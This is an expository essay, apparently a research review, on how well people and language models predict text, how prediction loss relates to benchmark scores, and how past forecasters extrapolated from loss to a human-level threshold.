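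Another objection is that the models are trained on far more text than a person encounters. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) estimates that an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. People would probably predict text better than models trained on only as many words as a child experiences. But that comparison would measure learning efficiency, and the forecasts extrapolate the scores of models trained on as much text as their developers could use.

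Critics also argue that the brain may predict language better than people can report. A model receives tokens directly and outputs probabilities, whereas a player has to read a screen, understand the rules and consciously choose an answer. One critic infers from people's skill at reading and writing that their real predictions are at least as good as a model's. This may be true, but the inference depends on skill with language being evidence of skill at prediction, which is close to what the experiments are meant to test.

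Others would prefer to compare people and models on writing, and to say that a model has reached human level once judges can no longer tell its articles from a person's. The researchers reply that they wanted to compare people and models on the task that models are trained to do. They point out that a model has to consider all the plausible continuations, while a writer needs only one.

An invented example shows how GPT-2-small can beat people at predicting text while writing much worse than they do. Suppose people write four kinds of article equally often. One person can write only one kind, and when predicting gives it a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. This person always writes a believable article but has an average surprisal of 4.99 bits. A model gives each kind a probability of 0.2 and the remaining 0.2 to gibberish. Its average surprisal is 2.32 bits, close to the entropy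 of 2 bits, but a fifth of what it writes is gibberish.

### What reading times show

Nobody appears to have repeated either of these games with models from 2025 or 2026. More recent evidence comes from psychologists, who use language models to study how people read.

People read predictable words faster, so reading times give some information about predictions that readers never report. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, used reading times from 181 people who read stories by pressing a key to reveal each word, and from 10 people whose eye movements were tracked as they read newspaper editorials. They first predicted the times from simple properties such as word length and position, then added each word's surprisal under a language model and measured how much the fit improved.

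Researchers used surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is to a model, to predict how long people take to read each word. They tested 17 language models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models predicted the text better, but their surprisal predicted reading times less accurately. The discrepancy was greatest for names, other nouns and adjectives. On these words, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, but people did not read them as quickly as this would imply.

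*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models of current sizes fit human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training. With more training, they predicted text better but fit reading times less well. Two billion tokens is more than Teahan and Cleary's highest estimate of what a 30-year-old has heard, 550 million words.

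Oh and Linzen attribute the difference to two kinds of memory. Models retain far more facts and phrases from training than people do, so a model is likely to predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers never knew this or have forgotten it. Models can also look back at every earlier word in a long text. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities near 1, while people predict them less accurately. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts that did not vary the demands on memory in a controlled way.

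These results are some evidence against the objection that people predict better than they can report. If readers' unspoken predictions were as good as a large model's, we would expect the large model's surprisal to match their reading times better than a small model's, but the small model's matches better. This is only indirect evidence about who predicts better, because reading speed depends on more than surprise. Oh and Schuler note that a famous name can slow readers down by bringing many associations to mind, even if they expected the name.

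When people write the missing word themselves, larger models resemble them more. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared human completions of 3,085 unfinished sentences, with at least 100 answers for each, to the predictions of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. People most often completed "He hated bees and feared encountering a", for example, with "hive". The models ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally ranked the answers more like people did, apparently because they relied less on common word sequences and more on meaning.

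Even so, the best model's probabilities correlated only moderately with the human ones (0.49), and it gave a probability of about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people had chosen. The sentences had no correct next word, so the experiment measured how closely a model's probabilities matched people's guesses. A model could match those guesses poorly and still predict real text very well, so the results do not show that the best model predicts worse than people.

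### Does predicting text require general intelligence?

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, suspected that only a human-level general intelligence could predict internet text as well as a person does. He noted that this would be false if GPT-3 already predicted text better than people, because GPT-3 plainly lacked human-level general intelligence. He would then expect AGI somewhat later, since GPT-3's successors might also have large blind spots.

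At the time, it was unclear whether GPT-3 had passed the human level. Omohundro's comparison put it behind people, and Branwen assumed the same in a 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match them. The later experiments met the condition that Kokotajlo had set. GPT-3 was right almost twice as often as the average player, and much smaller models, which wrote far less coherently than people, also beat the average player.

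This refutes the hypothesis if "as well as a person" means the average score of people under test conditions. Someone could still defend the hypothesis by using a highly trained predictor as the standard, or by arguing that the tests missed most of what people can predict. They would then need separate evidence of how well such people predict, because inferring it from their general intelligence would assume the link that the hypothesis asserts.

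The hypothesis fails because reasoning, like counting in the encyclopedia passage, may save few bits overall. In an invented passage of 1,000 tokens, only 10 depend on following an argument. A person averages 5 bits on the ordinary tokens and 1 bit on those 10. A model averages 3.5 bits on the ordinary tokens, because it predicts names, facts and stock phrases better, but 6 bits on the other 10, because it can't follow the argument. Over the whole passage, the person averages 4.96 bits and the model 3.53. The model would match the person with an advantage of only about 0.05 bits on each ordinary token.

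The same arithmetic applies to coherence. Suppose that at every step a model assigns a total probability of 0.001 to continuations no person would write, and is otherwise perfect. This adds 0.0014 bits per token to its loss. But if it writes a 5,000-token article by sampling from its own probabilities, the chance of at least one such error is over 99%.

Whether models or people predict better can depend on the test text. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that one can construct tasks on which people predict better than any language model. OpenAI's comparison on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on the wider context, put people's perplexity at 1 to 2 and GPT-3's at 3. This is weak evidence because OpenAI gave no source for the human figure, but knowing many facts and phrases helps less on such passages. Matching people on every kind of passage, including those that require reasoning,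 would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than matching their average performance on web pages.

The experiments also do not settle whether near-perfect prediction requires general intelligence. Mahoney's argument from the Turing test concerns a perfect predictor, and none of these studies showed a model coming close to that. As a model approaches the entropy of the text, further gains must also come from tokens that depend on reasoning. A forecaster who assumes that near-perfect prediction requires general intelligence cannot use a human score as the threshold, and would need to know the entropy of the text and how close to it a model must come.

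## Does better text prediction mean greater ability at other tasks?

GPT-3 predicted web text far better than people did but lacked their general abilities, so matching the human score was not enough for general intelligence. Loss could still be useful to forecasters if models with lower loss reliably do better at other tasks. They could then estimate what a model with a given loss will be able to do, without relying on a human threshold.

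### Test scores and compression across models

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this relationship in 31 publicly available language models. They measured a model's intelligence by its average score on sets of test questions, and chose twelve sets covering three areas. For each area, they also collected recent text of a similar kind, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

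| Area | Text to compress | Characters | Some of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 131 million | TriviaQA (quiz questions), MMLU (exam questions) |
| Programming | Public code, mostly Python | 98 million | HumanEval, DS-1000 (short programs) |
| Mathematics | Research papers | 101 million | GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (harder problems) |

The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93. A correlation of −1 would put every model exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. Scores differed from the line by about 3.1 percentage points, which is not much more than the effect of rewording the questions. Within each area the correlation was about −0.95. The 31 models came from many developers and differed in size, tokenizer and design, whereas earlier studies had mostly compared versions of a single model.

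Compression correlates more strongly with test scores when the compressed text resembles the material being tested. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. Scores on MMLU, which draws on textbooks, correlated better with compression of textbooks (−0.93) than of web pages (−0.89). A compression record on Wikipedia may therefore be a poor guide to a model's ability in programming or mathematics.

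The researchers also excluded three Qwen models from the mathematics results. These models scored higher than their compression predicted, and a separate check suggested that their training data had included test questions. Excluding them was reasonable, but developers can evidently raise scores by training on test-like material, without a matching improvement in compression.

A correlation across models does not show that better prediction causes higher scores, because larger models trained on more text improve at both. Forecasting only requires the two to keep improving together, but that depends on developers continuing to improve models in the same way. The linear relationship also can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, average accuracy was already above 80% and the correlation was weaker.

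Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a different curve in a follow-up on programming, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* They first ran newer code models on the earlier programming tests and found no clear correlation between compression and scores. They suspected that inconsistent answer formats and training on test-like material had distorted the scores, so they briefly trained every model further on 4,995 examples in the required format. This reduced one small model's empty answers on one test from 136 to 1. They also used more tests, covering several programming languages, and measured compression on code from after the models' training.

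With these changes, the correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself, was −0.956. In a logarithmic fit, each reduction of 0.01 bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, so later reductions add more points than earlier ones, whereas on a straight line each adds the same number. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line, but these figures are not directly comparable if one is in logarithms and the other in plain scores. The choice of fit makes little difference within the range of existing models but a large difference to forecasts beyond it.

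### From computing power to test scores

Forecasters have usually predicted test scores in two steps. They first estimate the loss a model would reach with a given amount of training computation, using a fitted formula called a scaling law. They then fit a curve relating existing models' scores to their losses, and read off the score at the estimated loss.

Suppose the best model has a loss of 3.2 bits per token and scores 50% on some test, and each reduction of 0.1 bits has so far added 5 points. If the scaling law predicts a loss of 2.8 bits with a hundred times more computation, the forecast score is 70%. If the loss turns out to be 2.9 bits, and each reduction of 0.1 bits now adds only 4 points, these two small errors together make the actual score 62%, 8 points below the forecast.

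Lukas Finnveden made an early forecast of this kind in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had published test results for eight models, the largest being GPT-3. It had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, more than was efficient for the small ones, so plotting scores against model size would have underestimated the gains from larger models. Finnveden instead plotted the scores against the logarithm of the loss. This assumes that a small model trained on a lot of text does as well on the tests as a large model trained on less, if their losses are equal. He called this assumption crucial and was happy to make it.

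He sorted the tests into eleven categories, including translation, quiz questions and reading comprehension, and rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. Most categories improved at similar rates. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters and a set of questions that people had written to fool language models. In arithmetic and unscrambling, scores stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose very quickly across the larger ones.

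Finnveden extended the trends with straight lines and with S-shaped curves. He concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times as much computation, costing around $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought such scores more likely than not with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better methods might reduce this to $10–100 billion, and five to ten years of cheaper hardware might reduce it further to $1–10 billion.

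He thought a model with such scores could automate much customer service and routine assistance, but probably not most human work. None of the tests came near the limits of human ability. He also thought that even perfect scores would give little direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas.

Later models were close to his trends. He added Google's PaLM in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), and PaLM 2 and GPT-4 a year later. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than twenty tests he had used. GPT-4's average was on the trend, though it did better than expected on school science questions and worse on two other tests, one on identifying the person a pronoun refers to and one combining reading with arithmetic.

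GPT-4 was a weak test of Finnveden's method. The four benchmarks were nearly saturated, and he had no published loss for GPT-4. He placed it on the graph using an outside estimate of its training computation, so an error in its position could have cancelled out an error in the predicted score. He had expected GPT-4 to beat a trend based on computation alone, because OpenAI had also improved its methods.

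The first step changed more than the second. In 2022, DeepMind's research on Chinchilla showed that developers could reach the same loss with less computation by training smaller models on more text. When Finnveden switched to DeepMind's formula, the graph predicted faster progress even before he added any new results.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Several recent studies support Finnveden's assumption as long as the training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relationship between a model's loss on one kind of text and its loss on other texts and tasks depended mostly on the training data. Model size, the tokenizer and even large differences in design generally had little effect.

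*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with different strategies for stretching a limited supply of data. Their average accuracy on five language tests fell on a single curve when plotted against bits per byte. On harder tests of mathematics, programming and quiz knowledge, most models scored close to chance, so the researchers measured how many bits per byte the models needed to encode the correct answers. These results also fell on a single curve, but they are weaker evidence about the ability to produce the answers because both measures are of prediction.

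In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence and use it to choose between model designs. The correspondence holds when models are trained on the same data, as the models they compare are. A trend over many years does not meet that condition, because developers have changed their training data between model generations.

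Which training data seems to produce the better model for a task can depend on the text used to measure loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports an example from published results for models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on ordinary web text, RedPajama models seemed to do better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, than C4 models with the same loss. The C4 models seemed better when loss was measured on computer code instead, even though the CoQA scores had not changed.

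They also examined how scores on 46 tests changed as the loss fell. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit a simple curve. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, rose and fell, or stayed flat and then jumped. Two research groups could also get different patterns from the same test. On a test of common sense, one group's scores followed a smooth curve while another's went up and down, perhaps because the second group gave its models fewer answer choices.

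This result is compatible with the close correlation that Huang and colleagues found. They averaged scores across several tests, so irregularities in individual tests partly cancelled out, and they chose well-trained models that could already do the tasks. Compression of suitable text seems to predict the average score of capable models fairly well. A forecaster can't assume the same regularity for one particular ability, especially one that models do not yet have.

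Even among models trained on identical data, better text prediction corresponds only roughly to better performance on other tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but scored slightly worse on the tests.

### Predicting scores without the loss

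Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and fitted test scores directly to training computation. The researchers, at Apple, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and used twelve tests. Their formula is

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the score after correcting for guessing, C is the training computation, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test.

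The formula gives an S-shaped curve. If −ln Q starts at 5.55 and halves with each tenfold increase in computation, the score rises from 0.4% to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. Each halving adds few points at first, many in the middle and fewer near the top.

To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to smaller training runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more computation. They tested two versions of the two-step method in the same way.

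| Method | Average relative error (%) | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct formula | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to score | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Two steps, S-curve from loss to score | 6.4 | 4.7 |

They attribute the difference to compounding, since an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. Another possibility is that the two-step curves fit less well, because on average they were also further from the scores of the smaller runs.

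The result suggests that forecasts of test scores may be more accurate without text prediction as an intermediate measure. But Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with at least 1,000 in Finnveden's long-range forecasts. They also found that, for each test, the fits were unreliable below a certain amount of computation, and they excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing. Their formula can therefore describe how an ability improves once it has appeared, but it is of little use for predicting when a new one will appear.

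Whether the formula holds also depends on the training data. When the researchers trained models only on general web text, scores on language tests still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics tests stayed at the level of guessing. A forecaster who had only those models would have no trend to extrapolate for code or mathematics.

### How a smooth loss can hide a jump

Many useful tasks require every step to be right. If such a task has 20 steps, each with the same chance of success, the chance of completing it is the accuracy per step raised to the power of 20. If each step depends on a single token, that accuracy also determines the model's surprisal at the correct token.

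| Accuracy per step (%) | Surprisal per step (bits) | Chance of completing all 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| 75 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| 80 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| 85 | 0.23 | 3.9 |
| 90 | 0.15 | 12.2 |
| 95 | 0.07 | 35.8 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 81.8 |

Accuracy per step rises steadily, but success on the whole task stays below 4% until per-step accuracy passes 85%, then climbs to over 80%. Someone who tested only whole tasks would see almost no improvement for four rows and then what looked like a sudden new ability.

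As with counting in the encyclopedia passage, the change would barely affect the loss. If only one token in a hundred belongs to steps like these, the improvement from 70% to 99% lowers the average loss by 0.005 bits per token.

The example assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. A model that checked its work could complete long tasks with lower accuracy per step. Researchers could also have predicted the jump in the example by measuring accuracy on single steps. Lourie, Hu and Cho note that changing the scoring method sometimes turns an apparent jump into a smooth curve, but that other jumps remain whichever method researchers use.

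A smooth loss curve can also be the sum of many sudden changes. Suppose a model learns a thousand skills at different points in training, each one suddenly, and each skill lowers the loss by 0.0005 bits per character. The loss then falls by half a bit per character, and the curve looks smooth. One could not tell from the curve alone which skill came next or whether it mattered.

### The argument over bits per character

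In November 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano debated whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden jumps. In the comments, a reader posted a graph of language models' scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by a year or two of ordinary progress. The reader concluded that GPT-3 had been fairly predictable.

Branwen replied that GPT-3 was important because it could do new tasks after seeing a few examples, not because of its score on that file. He knew of nobody who had used the trend to predict when this would happen. He argued that a score of 0.80 bits per character does not explain why a model at that level is useful when one at 0.90 is mostly not. He imagined asking a forecaster at what score a model could hack computers, which ability would come next, and how much money another 0.01 bits would be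 worth. The forecaster could answer none of these questions and could only offer to extend the trend line. Branwen thought people could use the score only to tell when a model had reached human level, which would be too late.

Another reader defended the line by comparing it to the number of transistors on a chip, which grew along a steady trend for decades. Nobody could have used that trend to predict the transistor density at which the smartphone would appear, but anyone who took it seriously knew that computing would change the world. The reader saw bits per character in the same way, as a continuous version of the Turing test, and argued that GPT-3's score alone showed that its abilities must be impressive.

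The first reader also pointed out that researchers study how prediction relates to other abilities. In Google's work on a chatbot, for example, models with lower perplexity gave more sensible and specific replies, and the relationship was nearly linear. He expected most abilities to follow this pattern, with a few exceptions such as arithmetic, and asked the other side to name a jump in ability they would bet on.

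The two sides were partly answering different questions. The trend in bits per character gave a reason to expect further large gains, which came with GPT-3 and its successors. But it did not show which abilities would emerge, and the chip comparison implies the same. Forecasting a particular ability requires a second curve, fitted to models that already show some of that ability. Finnveden had drawn such curves a year before the debate, including one for pronoun puzzles, an ability whose arrival Branwen's imagined forecaster could not date. GPT-4 later scored below the trend on those puzzles, though not on average. Finnveden had no data to fit for the abilities that worried Branwen most, such as breaking into computers.

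Later evidence supports Branwen on individual abilities, since only 39% of the tests that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined improved predictably, but it gives more support to the opposing view on broad averages. Forecasting AGI falls between these two cases, because AGI requires a wide range of abilities, including several that the tests in these studies did not cover. Trends in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete measure some of those missing abilities more directly.

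### Why post-training separates ability from loss

All of these fits use models trained mainly to predict text. Developers now add post-training, in which they may train the model on example answers or use reinforcement learning to make successful attempts at tasks more likely. Neither method is meant to improve the prediction of ordinary text.

Training a model to answer correctly can make it worse at predicting text. In the earlier example about the capital of Alaska, a perfect predictor of people's answers gives Juneau 80% and Anchorage 20%, and its average surprisal is 0.72 bits. If it answers by sampling from these probabilities, it is right 80% of the time. If reinforcement learning then raises the probability of Juneau to 99%, the model is right 99% of the time, but its average surprisal on people's answers rises to 1.34 bits, because each answer of "Anchorage" now has a surprisal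 of 6.6 bits.

Huang and colleagues left out post-trained models because, in their view, such models no longer predict arbitrary text, only answers to questions. They accepted the common belief that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining, the text-prediction stage, and that post-training changes it little.

*Information Capacity* (2025) measured compression before and after post-training, and found that post-training made modern language models worse at predicting plain text. The loss was greater in the latest models, whose developers use more elaborate post-training methods. Qwen3, the paper's example, went through several stages of reinforcement learning to acquire abilities such as extended reasoning and the use of software tools. Such a model would score worse on a compression benchmark after post-training, despite its new abilities.

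The boundary between the stages is also becoming less clear. *Information Capacity* notes that some developers now mix artificial instructions and answers into the pretraining text. The makers of Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, released a second version without this material. When developers don't release such a version, even a model that has only been pretrained may score higher on tests in ways that its loss on plain text does not reflect.

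Experiments show that text prediction and ability at other tasks do not always improve together. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters at three values of weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small, then trained each version further on reasoning tasks.

| Weight decay | Loss after pretraining | Reasoning scores after further training |
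|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | Lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | Noticeably better than at 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | Noticeably better than at 0.1 |

The version that predicted text best was the worst starting point for reasoning. A developer can produce this kind of exception on purpose, but it doesn't show that loss is useless, since the paper still finds that lower loss tends to go with better results.

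*zip2zip++* (2026), which is about shortening the token sequences that models process, includes a similar comparison. Its researchers added a stage of training on raw text before training on example answers. Among the five runs they list, the run with the best score on GSM8K's word problems, 67.8%, was the worst at predicting Wikipedia text, at 0.729 bits per byte. The run with the lowest score, 60.9%, predicted it better, at 0.712. These were single runs without a full control, so chance may account for part of the difference. In another run, training four times as long on example answers improved both measures, raising the GSM8K score from 62.3% to 67.2% and lowering bits per byte from 0.754 to 0.728.

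Developers can also improve results without changing the model or its loss by letting it work longer on each problem. The simplest way is to let it try several times. If a model writes a correct program in 20% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A user who can check the programs can then pick out the correct one. Krajewski and colleagues found that success on programming tests rose regularly with the number of attempts, and that extra attempts helped more for models trained with more computation.

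Writing out intermediate steps can also improve a model's answers. A model may give the right answer to a calculation a low probability if it has to answer at once, but a high one after it has written out the working. Most text on the internet gives results without their working, so getting better at using such steps may save few bits when compressing ordinary pages.

Outsiders can measure these effects only if they can obtain the probabilities a model assigns to a chosen text. They can do this for models with public weights, but developers of the leading closed models seldom publish comparable losses. When Finnveden added PaLM 2 to his graph, he had to estimate its loss from leaked figures for its size and training data.

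A forecaster could instead plot models' loss after pretraining against their scores after post-training. Huang and colleagues mention early evidence of such a relationship in mathematics, though only for LLaMA models. The curve would shift whenever developers found a better method of post-training or gave models more time to reason, so a forecaster using it would also have to predict those improvements.

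## What dates did forecasters get by extrapolating to a human score?

The main forecasts of when machines would reach a human score at predicting text appeared between 2007 and 2021, before anyone had tested people and language models on the same web pages. The forecasters therefore took the human score from Shannon's experiments or estimated it indirectly. Some predicted only when machines would reach that score, while others also expected something like general intelligence to come with it.

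### The threshold of 2007

In May 2007, Alexander Ratushnyak won the Hutter Prize's second award by compressing enwik8 to 1.319 bits per character. Baldrson announced the result on the technology news site Slashdot, in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*. Baldrson treated Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character as the range of human performance, and its upper end as the threshold for artificial intelligence, as Mahoney had in 1999. The remaining gap was 1.4%, not the 1% in the title. Baldrson gave no date, but thought the next winner would probably reach the threshold.

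Ratushnyak won again in May 2009 with the first winning entry to fall below 1.3 bits per character. It scored 1.276, though the Hutter Prize page prints 1.278. The program was still a file compressor with no new abilities, and the contest continued with a lower target. The result also did not show that the program predicted text as well as Shannon's subject, because Shannon used a 27-symbol alphabet and the contest used the raw bytes of Wikipedia.

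Progress had meanwhile slowed. The record fell by 0.147 bits per character in the 14 months before Baldrson's announcement, by 0.043 in the next two years, and by 0.053 in the eight and a half years after that. A straight line through the first 14 months would have reached 1.3 in July 2007 and Shannon's lower figure of 0.6 by the end of 2012.

Some readers of Baldrson's post raised objections that still apply. One wrote that people are bad at predicting text character by character, so the task had little to do with human intelligence. Another pointed out that much of the improvement came from people, not the program, arranging a built-in dictionary to suit this particular file. A third suggested that good predictions could come from either knowledge of the world or large stores of statistics, and that people could do far more with the knowledge.

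### A human score from rated sentences

Ten years later, *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017) produced the word perplexity of 12 that later forecasters used. The researchers took 400 sentences from the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of newspaper text, and kept the first eight words of each. They then had 24 language models finish the sentences, always choosing the most probable next word.

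A newspaper sentence about quadruplets began "Wednesday was the first day at school for". A model that looked only at the two preceding words continued it with "the first time in the first time in the" and kept repeating itself. One of the most advanced models continued it with text about the school's president.

The researchers mixed the models' sentences with the originals and had 288 people rate them. The ratio of "clearly human" to "clearly unhuman" ratings was 7.95 for the original sentences and 3.51 for those of the best model, which had a perplexity of 33.6. A cubic curve fitted to the models' results reached 7.95 at a perplexity of 12.

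The curve fitted the existing models closely, but there were no data between perplexities of 33.6 and 12, and the scores of the better models were erratic. One with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54, while another with a perplexity of 45.3 scored 2.39. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the figure of 12 mainly because it was so far beyond the data.

Shen and colleagues found support for a perplexity of 12 in Shannon's work. They took his lower bound as 0.648 bits per character and the average word as 5.5 characters, which gives 3.56 bits per word, a perplexity of 11.8. But no person achieved the lower bound as a score. Shannon's upper figure of 1.3 bits per character gives 7.15 bits per word, a perplexity of 142, so any result from 12 to 142 would have agreed with his range.

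The fitted curves also imply that a model comparable to humans would guess 40.5% of words correctly on the first try. In the podcast experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, the average person guessed 28%. Even a 2017 model that relied on counts of five-word sequences got 31.2% on newspaper text. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 12 is the perplexity of a machine whose sentences look human, and that people themselves would score much worse.

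The researchers concluded that language models needed "about 10 to 20 more years" of research to reach human performance, which means 2027 to 2037. Their graphs mark the year researchers first used each kind of model, but the paper does not show how they calculated the dates. They called the study preliminary and made no claim about AGI. They also said a perfect model should score better than 12, because raters had judged some of the original sentences clearly inhuman.

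By late 2026, the earlier date had not arrived, and there was little to check it against. OpenAI had left the 1 Billion Word Benchmark out of its GPT-3 results because some of the test text was in the training data. If human performance means how well people guess the next word, the forecast was much too late, because GPT-2 passed the average person in 2019.

### How much more computation than GPT-3?

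In 2020 Branwen estimated how much more computation GPT-3 would have needed to predict web text as well as people do. He used OpenAI's scaling law for its GPT-3 models,

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where the loss is apparently in nats per token. C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, so its loss by the formula is 1.73. Branwen assumed that people would score about half of that, or 0.86. Solving

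2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

gives x = 2.2 million, the factor by which computation would have to grow. The factor is so large because the exponent is so small. Halving the loss takes 2 to the power of 1/0.048, or about 1.9 million times as much computation, and rounding the target down to 0.86 accounts for the rest.

He then calculated two dates. For the first, he assumed that the computation used in the largest AI projects would keep doubling every 3.4 months. For the second, he assumed that GPT-3 had cost $5 million, that the cost of a given level of performance would halve every 16 months, and that a developer would pay $1 billion.

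| Assumption | Branwen's result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Computation doubles every 3.4 months | 22 doublings, 6.3 years, 2027 | 21.1 doublings, 6.0 years, 2026 |
| Cost halves every 16 months | 14 halvings, 18 years, 2038 | 13.4 halvings, 17.9 years, 2038 |

The dates differ by more than a decade because the first was calculated with no limit on spending. Multiplying GPT-3's cost by 2.2 million gives $11 trillion. Six years of falling costs would reduce that to about $500 billion, still 100,000 times what GPT-3 cost. Branwen himself thought 2027 "a little unlikely".

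The human score is the weakest part of the calculation. Branwen had searched for measurements of how well people predict web text and found none, so the halving was an assumption. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, from the same year, gives a human score of about 0.7 bits per character. If a token averages four characters, that is 1.94 nats per token, which is worse than GPT-3's 1.73. The target of 0.86 nats per token is 0.31 bits per character, about half of Shannon's lower bound.

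With 1.94 as the target, the scaling law gives about 350 petaflop/s-days, a tenth of what OpenAI had already used for GPT-3. This does not prove that GPT-3 had passed people, since the 0.7 did not come from the same text. Branwen's two human scores imply amounts of computation that differ by a factor of more than 20 million, so the answer depends heavily on a number that nobody had measured.

Units may have caused part of the confusion. GPT-3's 1.73 looks much worse than 0.7 because it is per token, while 0.7 is per character. Branwen makes a similar slip in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, writing that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss from about 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 is in bits, and GPT-3's loss in bits is about 2.5, so the loss fell by only about a quarter.

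Branwen did find a mistake of this kind in Omohundro's comparison of GPT-3 with people. GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 was measured on the Penn Treebank, while the human figure of 12 came from Shen and colleagues' work with the 1 Billion Word Benchmark. The choice of test made a clear difference for GPT-2, which scored 35.8 on the Penn Treebank and 42.2 on the 1 Billion Word Benchmark. GPT-3 had no published result on the 1 Billion Word Benchmark to compare with the human figure.

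In later experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-3 predicted text much better than people did. Both of Branwen's dates were therefore too late for human-level prediction, which had arrived before he made the forecast. A loss of 0.86 on web text is a much harder target than human-level prediction. The formula has no lower limit, so it implies that enough computation would reach that loss, but text has some entropy that no amount of computation can remove.

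### Straight lines through the record scores

In 2021 Matthew Barnett, who researches AI forecasting, extrapolated the scores themselves instead of the computation behind them. He needed one threshold for benchmarks that used different units, so he converted bits per character to word perplexity by

word perplexity = 2^(bits per character × characters per word).

He cited an average of about 5.1 characters for an English word and 5.6 for a word in the Penn Treebank. The second figure gives these values:

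| Score | Bits per character | Bits per word | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's lower figure | 0.60 | 3.36 | 10.3 |
| Shen and colleagues' human estimate | 0.64 | 3.58 | 12 |
| GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank | 0.78 | 4.36 | 20.5 |
| Shannon's upper figure | 1.30 | 7.28 | 155 |

GPT-3 had already passed Shannon's upper figure by a wide margin. Barnett did not find this surprising, because people don't practise guessing the next character, however well they know English. His main threshold was 0.6, an estimate of the entropy of English. He called it human-level, but noted that a model whose probabilities exactly matched those of the text would be superhuman.

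Barnett took his data from Papers With Code, a website where researchers submitted their results. He used every language-modelling benchmark that had at least five record-setting papers, including one from 2020 or later. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the records, measured in bits, and found the date when the line reached 0.6.

He fitted the lines in two ways. The first used one point for each new record, on the day it was published. The second used the current record every 14 days. Suppose a record is 1.2 in year 0, falls to 1.1 in year 1 and 1.0 in year 2, and then stays at 1.0 until year 5. The first method leaves out the three years without progress, so its line reaches 0.6 in year 6. The second includes them, so its line is flatter and reaches 0.6 in about year 12.

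With the first method, the median date was 18 June 2022, within a year of the forecast, and the mean was 23 December 2024. The mean was later partly because the trend line for one benchmark, the character-level Penn Treebank, did not reach 0.6 until 2034. Barnett also tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8, which changed the result by only a few years.

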